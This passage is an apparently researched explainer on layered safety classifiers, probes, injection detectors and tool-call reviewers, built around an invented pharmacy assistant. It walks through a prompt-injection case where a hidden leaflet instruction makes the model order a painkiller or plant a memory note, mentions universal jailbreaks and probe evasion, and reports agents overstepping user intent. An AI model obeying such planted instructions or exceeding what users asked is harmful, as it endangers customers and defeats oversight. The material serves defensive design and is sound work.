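The first stage makes up 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the total, which is the share the paper reports. It uses little compute per input, but its share is large because it runs on every input.

By this formula, the cascade uses 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, a 2.3-fold reduction. Cunningham and colleagues report a 5.4-fold reduction relative to their older exchange classifier, but they attribute a threefold reduction to the newer second-stage model and its more efficient software. That leaves a reduction of about 1.8-fold from the cascade itself. The published figures are rounded, so the difference between 1.8 and 2.3 may not mean much.

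By the same formula, halving the escalated share would cut the total cost by 12%, while halving the cost of the first stage would cut it by 38%.

At these prices, a cascade costs more than its second stage alone once the service escalates more than two thirds of its messages. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes a fast first classifier that only decides whether content is related to biology. That works for a general chatbot, where most conversations are about something else. In a pharmacy, a first stage that checks whether a message concerns medicines would escalate nearly everything. At 80% escalation, the cascade would cost 0.333 + 0.80 = 1.13 times as much as the second stage alone, so the pharmacy would do better to drop the first stage. The escalated share can also jump within a day, for instance when a recall prompts a flood of worried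 questions, so the second stage needs spare capacity.

Anthropic's cascade does not seem to have lost robustness. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.009 per thousand, the same rate as for the single exchange classifier before it. No participant in the bounty programme found a single attack that drew full answers to all eight target questions. However, a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on most questions in a field, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results may therefore understate what a determined expert can do.

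### How an activation probe works

The first stage accounts for most of the cost, so the obvious way to save money is to make that stage nearly free. A separate guard model has to read the whole conversation again. Researchers at Anthropic estimated in 2025 that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of inference. An activation probe avoids this second reading by reusing numbers that the main model has already computed.

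At each token t, Anthropic's probe takes the activations from all layers of the model as one long list of numbers, ψ_t. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

The probability of harm is 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t)), where z_t is the score, so a score of 0 means 50%, a score of 3 means 95% and a score of −3 means 5%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that computing the score for a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a small guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

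Scores for single tokens are erratic. In a harmless leaflet, the word "overdose" might score 8 while the 15 tokens before it score −2. That score alone would mark the text as almost certainly harmful and stop the answer. During training, the probe therefore averages the scores of the last 16 tokens, which here gives −1.4, or a 20% probability of harm. In live use, Anthropic instead uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

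The training data are also a problem, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to judge every token. Two answers might begin with the same four accurate sentences about paracetamol, then one gives a correct dose and the other a dangerous one. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling the shared sentences harmful in the first exchange and harmless in the second, so it would learn to give safe text a 50% probability of harm.

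Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the penalty at each token. With z̄ for the smoothed score, the weight is:

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / (sum of exp(z̄) over all tokens in the exchange)

If four positions have smoothed scores of −3, −2, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.2%, 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.4%, so nearly all the penalty depends on the position with the highest score. When a harmful exchange has a harmless opening, scoring that opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the penalty. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring position is the one closest to a false alarm. This weighting suits streaming, where a single flag at any token cuts off the rest of the answer.

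Both changes helped. On recorded red-team attacks, probes with both smoothing and weighting let the fewest through, and probes with neither let the most through. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against probes that read all layers, fewer than against probes that read only a few. But the people who wrote those attacks were not trying to beat the probe. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did, which a pharmacy would have to watch.

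Other work supports using probes as a first stage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models set up as monitors. The paper adds that a company must decide in advance which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each, and may overlook some. The overhead of running many probes at once seems manageable, since *GateWatch* (2026) stress-tests a design with 1,000 of them. *GateWatch* also points out that ordinary probes give no readable reason for a decision, so if one stops a customer's answer, the pharmacist who reviews the case sees only a score.

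### Anthropic's production system

In the production system, a probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, whereas in a plain cascade the second stage alone decides. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.75, so a high probe score can outweigh a classifier score that indicates no problem. The second stage still cannot catch an attack that the probe fails to escalate.

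Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system ordinarily scores live traffic without acting on it.

| | Two-stage system | Production system |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Small separate classifier | Activation probe |
| Share escalated | About 10% | About 5.5% |
| Cost relative to separate input and output classifiers | 27.8% | 3.5% |
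| Refusals on production traffic | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 5 | 1 |
| Red-team queries | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.009 | 0.005 |

The formula closely matches the reported cost reduction. If the probe costs nothing, the total is 0.055 × c2. The two-stage system cost 0.433 × c2, or 7.9 times as much, and Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of roughly eight times. They also mention a hundredfold saving over running the Haiku-based classifier on every exchange, but that figure comes from a test set of exchanges about weapons. At the escalation rate in real traffic, the saving would be about eighteenfold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says the system would add about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4 traffic.

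The production system did worse than the two-stage system on refusals, with 500 per million exchanges compared with 360. The probe's false alarms on scientific requests suggest that it is the cause, but the systems guarded different models at different times, so it may not be. Anthropic describes this 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for its first classifiers in 2025. The drop is 32% if the baseline is instead the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured when they rebuilt the first design for their own comparison. Anthropic's summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries, which may include some real attacks.

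The red-team result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The programme took an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. If the production system were only as strong as the two-stage system, 198,000 queries would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The lower rate is therefore no evidence that the probe made the system stronger. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak, but outside experts found one against the two-stage system that nobody in the programme had found.

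These results cover one model over one month. They do not establish which arrangement guards the Claude models that Anthropic has released since.

### Cheap first stages without a probe

A pharmacy that rents its main model cannot attach a probe, but it can look for another first stage that needs little compute. Majhi and colleagues built GuardChain, which checks prompts in up to three steps. The first step looks for fixed text patterns. The second uses LightGBM, a set of decision trees that runs on a CPU and works mainly from word frequencies. It blocks prompts that it scores above 0.65, passes those below 0.35 and sends the rest to the third step, Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a GPU.

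When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training data, only 1.9% reached the GPU. But the full chain was less accurate than either of its learned parts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.911, compared with 0.968 for LightGBM alone and 0.960 for Mamba alone. The drop appears as soon as the fixed patterns go in front of LightGBM, so the patterns probably misclassify many prompts that then never reach a better classifier.

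Majhi and colleagues then tested attacks from five collections excluded from training. LightGBM confidently classified 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks (72%) as safe, so they never reached the GPU stage. Because LightGBM relied on word frequencies, it gave almost no weight to words absent from its training data and rated unfamiliar attacks as safe rather than uncertain. The GPU stage recovered 397 attacks and raised the F1 score from 0.435 to 0.573. Mamba alone scored 0.981, but 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 0.985.

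This is a serious problem for any cascade that escalates only messages with uncertain first-stage scores. Widening the band of uncertain scores from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of the midpoint helped a little, raising the F1 score from 0.478 to 0.573. But widening the band doesn't help catch an attack that scores near zero. To find those attacks, the pharmacy also has to send the second stage some messages that got low scores in the first.

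Classifiers that need little compute can still get some prompts right that larger models get wrong. On prompts with deliberately altered characters, LightGBM scored 0.948 and the fine-tuned Gemma model only 0.687. On familiar data, only 23% of the errors made by either a support vector machine or Mamba were made by both.

GuardChain saves less money than it first appears to. For the unfamiliar prompts, Majhi and colleagues put its cost at $3.58 per million, against $6.80 for Mamba alone. The $3.58 matches a calculation that counts only the GPU stage for escalated prompts, although LightGBM has processed them too. Counting both stages gives $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15. The chain was also slower, at 42.8 milliseconds against 24.3, because LightGBM takes longer on its CPU than Mamba does on a GPU.

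### When two layers miss the same cases

The 1% joint miss rate in the first example assumed that the two classifiers make independent errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that read the same input, with p1 and p2 for their miss rates and ρ for the correlation between their misses:

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

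If two classifiers each miss 10%, both miss 1% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second classifier still stops 45% of what the first one misses, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to stop 90%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such correlations on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a guard should block. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. When Yang paired one of the judges with a set of 174 fixed text rules that missed 13.4% alone, the pair missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. Adding a judge from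 another company helped little, because its misses overlapped with those of the Claude judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other.

So a second layer seems to help more when it works in a different way, even if it is no more accurate. Yang added a set of rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but did not improve a stack of three judges, because the judges already caught all the new cases it caught. Yang does not claim to have shown that the layers are independent, because the sample is too small and nobody was trying to get past the guards. The rules also missed 53% of cases from an area they did not cover.

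Some of the overlap arises because certain cases are hard, regardless of how the guards work. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how it is measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack several times against a model with no safeguards, and any two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of their seven safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that level. Adding a different kind of classifier may therefore help little with the hardest requests.

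Common-mode failure is a particular worry when a model helps to guard itself. Anthropic's probe reads the activations of the model it protects, and its second stage comes from the same family of models. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that when several safeguards depend on one network, an input that makes the network behave unusually may mislead several of them at once. In their tests, one probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time on ordinary prompts, but it blocked none of the prompts that the automated attack had tuned against it. On a second model it blocked 49%. Anthropic states in its summary that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs. These results are a reason not to assume this, though Alotaibi and Ahmed used small models from 2023 and a probe that read only one layer and only the prompt.

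Cunningham and colleagues use a rank correlation to show that their probe judges attacks differently from a separate classifier. This compares how two classifiers order all the attacks, so it cannot be used as ρ in the formula. Two classifiers may order most attacks differently and still both miss the same few. The results of combining the two classifiers are better evidence. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier missed substantially fewer recorded attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of separate classifiers that uses more compute. Anthropic tuned the combination weights on the same attacks it used for the test, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

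The number of joint misses also depends on what happens to cases that a classifier sends to a person. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if all 47 count as caught, and 9.8% if none do. A pharmacy with nobody on duty overnight should use the 9.8% figure for those hours.

The pharmacy can estimate its joint miss rate by running every layer on the same set of harmful messages and counting those that all the layers miss. It should also test the assembled system on harmless messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured their seven safeguards separately and together. The separate measurements implied that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

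## Where do checks belong when the model reads outside content and uses tools?

Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in a leaflet in the pharmacy's library to order a strong painkiller for delivery to a stranger. A customer asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets and requests a refill of the tablets. The software retrieves the leaflet, and the model follows the hidden instruction as if the customer had written it, which is called a prompt injection. The model places both orders and tells the customer, correctly, that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that the tablets are on their way. The input classifier receives only the customer's harmless message, and the exchange classifier receives only that message and the model's good answer. Neither receives the leaflet or the painkiller order.

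Showing the order to an ordinary guard model would not help much. *AgentTrust* (2026) explains that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes files depends on the surrounding text, although what matters is that nobody can undo the deletion. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guardrails on 160 proposed actions, half with valid permission and half without. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. A refund or an order for tablets contains no harmful content, and whether it is allowed depends on who authorised it.

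When a model reads outside content, uses tools, keeps a memory and delegates work, the service has five more places for a check. At each one, a fixed rule can handle some cases without a classifier.

| Position | What a classifier can judge | What a fixed rule can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved content, before it enters the context | Whether the text tries to instruct the model | Whether the file matches the manufacturer's original |
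| Proposed tool call | Whether the call fits what the customer asked for | Whether the prescription, quantity and address are valid |
| Tool result | Whether the returned text contains instructions | Which fields the tool may return, and in what format |
| Memory write | Whether a note records a fact or plants an instruction | Who may change which entries, and when they expire |
| Message between models | Whether a delegated task exceeds the customer's request | Which tools the receiving model may use |

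### Screening incoming text

A service can catch the hidden instruction before the model reads it. A small classifier scores each leaflet passage or tool result, and the service drops whatever the classifier flags.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen such detectors on two simulations of agents at work. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, office tasks and team chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Without using a model, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each task, so every result was harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data and ran the calls again. The comparison also includes BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code with planted attacks. In the table, the two columns on harmless content use each detector's default threshold, and the last three columns use a threshold that flags 1% of harmless text.

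| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
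| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

An AgentDojo task produces 3.5 tool results on average, and one false alarm is enough to block it, so PIGuard blocks about 60% of harmless tasks while flagging about 30% of results. One flagged result was a single line confirming a password change.

PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA, which supplied 1,116 of its training inputs, and near the bottom on AgentDojo. Its training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unlike the training data. Horizon-Labs was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and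 Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training sources.

A published score is therefore of little use to the pharmacy, which should test detectors on its own leaflets. It should also expect to miss more attacks than Liu's figures suggest, because Liu used fixed texts from public benchmarks, whereas an attacker can revise a text until it gets past the detector. Most detectors also missed most of the BIPIA attacks that asked the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. Apart from PIGuard, the best detector caught 39% of them.

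### Limiting permissions and separating data

Other researchers assume that some injections will get through, so they limit what the model can do afterwards. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the model should only propose actions and that software outside the model should authorise them.

The pharmacy can begin with permissions, limiting its order tool to refills for the customer who is logged in. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which an item can be added to a shopping cart only if its identifier came from the matching record in the order history. This rule would block a painkiller that the model found in a leaflet, even if the pharmacy sells it.

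When ordinary software can decide a question exactly, a classifier can only add errors. Jing and colleagues collected 1,594 access requests that policy software (OpenFGA and Cedar) already answers, and tested three language models on 1,215 of them. The best model agreed with the software 99.1% of the time. It wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Adding a second model as a reviewer removed the wrong approval but blocked 171 requests that should have been approved.

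Many rules are too vague for permissions, though. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A classifier estimated that the built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human annotators' judgments suggest the true share is lower. A permission can block a command or a file path, but enforcing "never commit secrets" requires reading the content. The pharmacy's most important rule, to order only what the customer asked for, poses the same difficulty.

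Information-flow control can avoid this by tracking where data came from. The software labels the customer's message as trusted and the leaflet as untrusted, and it treats anything the model derives from both as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced the FIDES system, sets two rules. A tool call with real consequences may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted, and data may go only to people entitled to read it. The second rule alone doesn't stop an injection, but it limits what an attacker can extract.

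Taken literally, the first rule would also stop the refill the customer requested, because everything the model writes after reading the leaflet is untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer designs avoid this. The software stores the leaflet in a variable that the planning model cannot see, and a second model with no tools reads it and writes the answer about ibuprofen. The planning model orders the refill using only the customer's message. In CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the plan cannot depend on anything the tools return. FIDES lets the planning model open the variable, but then restricts its later actions.

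These designs can guarantee that untrusted text never triggers an order, which no classifier can guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the labels and rules are right, and *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL relies on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

### How much usefulness each approach costs

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every task contains at least one outside instruction that the model needs to follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The results below are for GPT-4o, an older model.

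| Defence | Approach | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | Screens text | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Screens text | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Screens text | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Progent | Limits tools | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | Separates data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
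| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks changes | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard dropped helpful instructions along with malicious ones. Prompt Guard 2 did not interfere with the harmless tasks, but under attack it discarded whole tool results, including the useful information in them. More than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it fixes its plan in advance and every task here required changing it. Li helped develop both PIGuard and DRIFT, so there is no obvious bias toward either approach.

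The pharmacy would probably lose less from fixed controls, because a refill takes only a few steps and the software can plan them from the customer's message. AgentDyn tasks take 7.1 steps on average and offer the model about 33 tools. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the model to change its plan, and there Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from fixed controls at up to 30%.

Kolluri and colleagues also object to how researchers measure this loss. Tests usually compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that needs no approval, but companies seldom let an unprotected agent take serious actions without asking someone. Li and colleagues told their agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation. If people can approve doubtful cases, data labels help by reducing the number of those cases. On AgentDojo, basic labels cut the number of approvals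 by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the share of tasks completed. Approvals might not have improved CaMeL's results on AgentDyn, since its problem there was the fixed plan.

### Classifiers on the proposed call

A classifier can also check a tool call just before the software runs it. The guard model in *ToolSafe* (2026) judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call is unsafe. *StepGuard* (2026) explains that the last two are separate because a conversation can contain an injection and still be safe if the model ignores it. In the pharmacy, a service that stopped every conversation involving the tampered leaflet would also stop the refill the customer wanted.

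Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system. Fixed rules allow edits inside the project folder and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. A cascade of two classifiers checks the rest. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so text hidden in a file cannot directly influence it. But it also can't tell whether the agent found an order number in a real record or made it up. A separate probe scans tool results. When the probe flags one, the software keeps the content and adds a warning for the main model, so a false alarm does much less harm than in AgentDyn.

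The two classifiers together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague remark by the user as permission. The pharmacy could face the same problem if a customer writes "sort out my tablets" and the assistant orders everything on the record.

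OpenAI takes a similar approach in its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox that limits what they can affect. A second agent reviews the other 720 and denies seven. On synthetic tests, this reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. It caught 90.2% across all categories, although many of the misses were minor. Trębacz and colleagues say that their red-teamers misled the reviewer in some cases and that it does not guarantee security.

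These figures come from the developers. An independent stress test of auto mode reportedly had much worse results. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, says that in a sample of 253, auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and wrongly stopped 19.8% of the others. Among the types of action that the classifier checks, it missed 70.3%. Fixed rules allowed the other actions without sending them to the classifier. The summary is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a broad allow rule can let actions bypass a good classifier.

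A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs appears much more favourable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguard was only 0.09%, so the classifiers had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about reviewers, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. The software developer Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

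A probe on the main model's activations could also check tool calls. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that a simple probe caught 88% of injected AgentDojo calls on one open model and 89% on another, but it flagged 10% of harmless calls. At 3.5 calls per task, about 31% of tasks would have at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

### Asking the user

The pharmacy could show each order to the customer and wait for approval, but this depends on the customer reading it. In a study for Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake,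 so the study may understate how careful people are with their own systems.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic says Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. A pharmacy customer would see one request per order, naming a familiar medicine, and would probably notice a strange address. Ordinary software should write that request from the order, because a misled model could describe it wrongly.

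Kolluri and colleagues suggest asking people to approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each task separately. That would be a poor choice for the leaflet, because the customer would also be approving its hidden text.

### Memory and messages between models

An injection can outlast the conversation if the assistant has a memory. Suppose the leaflet's hidden text makes the model save a note that the customer prefers deliveries to a different address. The note stays even if the pharmacy replaces the leaflet the next day. Kasneci and Kasneci warn, in a conceptual argument without measurements, that a system can later treat such entries as legitimate knowledge. A classifier can check whether a proposed note came from the customer's own words. The pharmacy doesn't need a classifier for addresses, because a fixed rule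 can allow changes only through the customer's account page. Free-text notes should keep the label of their source, so that the system doesn't later trust a note that came from an untrusted leaflet.

Delegation also hides who asked for what. When one model passes a task to another, the second model receives the instruction as if it were the user's message, so a classifier watching only the second model can't tell whether the user asked for it. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first model hands it over and can refuse it there. Before the results go back, it also checks the second model's actions, in case something that model read has misled it. If the actions look suspicious, it adds a warning. The pharmacy can remove most of this risk by not giving the model that reads leaflets permission to use the order tool.

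### The leaflet with the hidden order

Screening is easier for the pharmacy than for an agent that browses the web, because the pharmacy's leaflets rarely change. It can scan each leaflet once, when it enters the library, and have a person read any that the detector flags. Even a 10% false positive rate on 2,000 leaflets means a one-time review of 200, so the pharmacy can set a much lower threshold than a live service could. It can also compare each file with the manufacturer's original, which would reveal tampering by anyone except the manufacturer.

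If the instruction still reaches the model, the order for the painkiller fails three fixed rules. The customer has no prescription for the drug, the drug does not appear in the order history, and the address is not on the account. These rules work no matter how cleverly the attacker words the instruction.

If a hidden instruction told the model to order a refill of the customer's own tablets that the customer had not requested, the order would pass all three rules. Data separation would stop it, because the model that reads the leaflet cannot place orders. A classifier that compares the order with the customer's message should usually flag it, and the customer might reject it when asked. If all of these fail, the cap of one refill a month limits the damage to an unwanted parcel.

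Controls on actions don't help if the leaflet instead makes the assistant recommend a dangerous dose, because the assistant calls no tool. The rules in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* don't cover this case, since the paper treats answers to the user as inconsequential. At a pharmacy, a wrong dose may do more harm than a wrong order. The pharmacy can rely mainly on fixed rules to protect its orders, but it still needs to screen the leaflets and check each answer with an exchange classifier to protect its advice.

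## How does one decide which control points are critical?

The pharmacy could now have a dozen checks on its prompts, leaflets, record lookups, orders, answers and logs, and it cannot give them all equal attention. In HACCP, a critical control point always needs a validated limit, monitoring and a written plan for failures, while other controls need these only where they are useful. The 2022 edition of *General Principles of Food Hygiene* added a decision tree for choosing the critical points.

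### Listing the hazards first

The tree applies only to significant hazards, so the team starts by listing hazards. *General Principles of Food Hygiene* says each entry should be specific and name a source, such as metal from a blade that broke during chopping. Some businesses may group their hazards instead, but the hazards in a group can need different controls. Cooking kills ordinary bacteria, for example, but leaves some spores alive. "Harmful content" has the same problem as a group, because it covers both a dangerous dose and a leaked prescription, and no single check handles both.

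The team then rates how likely and how severe each hazard would be with good general practice in place but no further control. If the team also counted the control it was assessing, a good control would make the hazard it addresses look insignificant. The team should also consider known misuse. The standard's example is a soup mix that is meant to be cooked, but that many people stir uncooked into a dip. Similarly, a pharmacy's customers might ask about a dose for a dog, or for a toddler when the leaflet covers only adults.

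### The four questions

For each significant hazard, the team asks up to four questions at each step:

1. Can prerequisite programmes control the hazard well enough at this step? If they can, the step is not critical.
2. Is there a specific control for the hazard at this step? If there is none, the step is not critical, and the team looks for a control at later steps.
3. Will a later step prevent the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, the later step should be the critical control point.
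4. Can this step prevent the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If it can, the step is critical. If it can't, the team has to change the step, the process or the product, and then start again.

On the cooked-chicken line, nearly every step has a safety rule, but few steps are critical. Hand washing is general hygiene. Raw chicken must arrive cold, which slows the growth of *Salmonella*, but the oven kills the bacteria later. Workers inspect the slicer blade for chips, but if the factory has a metal detector after packing, it catches the fragments. That leaves the oven, the chiller and the metal detector as the critical steps. The other rules still matter, partly because an oven validated for ordinary raw chicken might not make a badly contaminated batch safe.

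The team can check its result by asking what staff would have to do after a failure. When a process misses a critical limit, the food is probably unsafe and staff must deal with that food. After a lapse in good practice, they usually only have to correct the procedure. If the pharmacy's injection detector for leaflets stopped for ten minutes while the rules on orders kept working, staff would restart it and probably scan the new leaflets again. If the permission check on customer records stopped for ten minutes, they would have to find everyone who had seen someone else's prescriptions.

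The questions have yes-or-no answers, which suits an oven that kills practically all *Salmonella*. A classifier catches only some harmful cases, so the pharmacy has to decide how many misses it can accept before answering the last two questions.

Layering classifiers also makes it harder to decide which steps are critical. According to *General Principles of Food Hygiene*, a step is not critical if another step has a control for the same hazard, but two steps are both critical if their controls work in combination. A careless team could call none of the layers critical, or all of them, depending on which rule it used. The team can tell which rule applies by first asking whether one layer would be enough by itself.

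### Too many critical points, or too few

A team that calls every check critical out of caution may make serious failures easier to overlook. If the pharmacy had twelve critical control points and each missed its limit once a month, staff would face a failure about every two and a half days. Each time, they would have to stop part of the service, trace the affected customers and write a report. They would probably come to treat failures as routine, including the rare one that put customers in danger. The team also might not have time to validate any of the twelve limits well.

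A team can also make the opposite mistake and leave an essential step to general good practice. If the assistant can look up prescriptions, for example, one permission check controls whose prescriptions it can open. Software teams usually treat access control as one of the basics, like patching, which is right for most of it but not for this check. If the pharmacy treats it the same way, it may test the check at launch and review it once a year, and a change to the login software could break it in between.

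Some controls fall between routine and critical. The standard describes good practices that need greater attention, such as cleaning surfaces that touch ready-to-eat food, and suggests monitoring these more often. The pharmacy could treat scanning new leaflets this way.

### The pharmacy's hazard table

The ratings below are judgments about an invented service. Likelihood is rated as if the pharmacy had good general practice but none of the controls in the table.

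| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Step | Existing control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose advice | Can kill | High | Prompt | Input classifier | Not critical |
| | | | Leaflet retrieval | Comparison with the manufacturer's file | Not critical |
| | | | Answer, before delivery | Exchange classifier | Essential but too weak, so redesign |
| Disclosure of another customer's records | Serious and irreversible | High | Prompt | Input classifier | Not critical |
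| | | | Record lookup | Permission check | Critical |
| | | | Answer, before delivery | Classifier for personal data | Not critical |
| An order nobody asked for | Moderate, or serious if the medicine is wrong | Medium | Leaflet retrieval | Injection detector | Not critical |
| | | | Order | Rules on prescription, quantity and address | Critical |
| | | | Order | Classifier that compares the order with the customer's message | Not critical |
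| Help with misuse of medicines | Can kill | Low, but deliberate | Prompt | Input classifier | Critical in combination with the exchange classifier |
| | | | Answer, before delivery | Exchange classifier | Critical in combination with the input classifier |
| | | | Log | Nightly review | Not critical |

Of the twelve controls, four are critical, seven are not, and for one the pharmacy must redesign the service. The same exchange classifier appears twice with different results because the tree assesses a control against one hazard at a time.

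### Dangerous dose advice

If a customer asks an innocent question and the model gets the dose wrong, an input classifier can't catch the error because it checks only the question. Comparing leaflets with the manufacturer's files catches tampered leaflets, but the model can still misread a genuine one. Log review happens after the customer has read the answer, so the exchange classifier is the critical control point for this error.

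Whether the exchange classifier is good enough depends on how many dangerous answers it would let through and how many the pharmacy can accept. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers about doses each day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. That is 10 a day, or 3,650 a year. A classifier that misses 10% of them would let 365 through. If the pharmacy can accept only one a year, the classifier can miss only about 0.03%. Even on easier material, the best systems in the BELLS-O comparison missed 4% to 7%.

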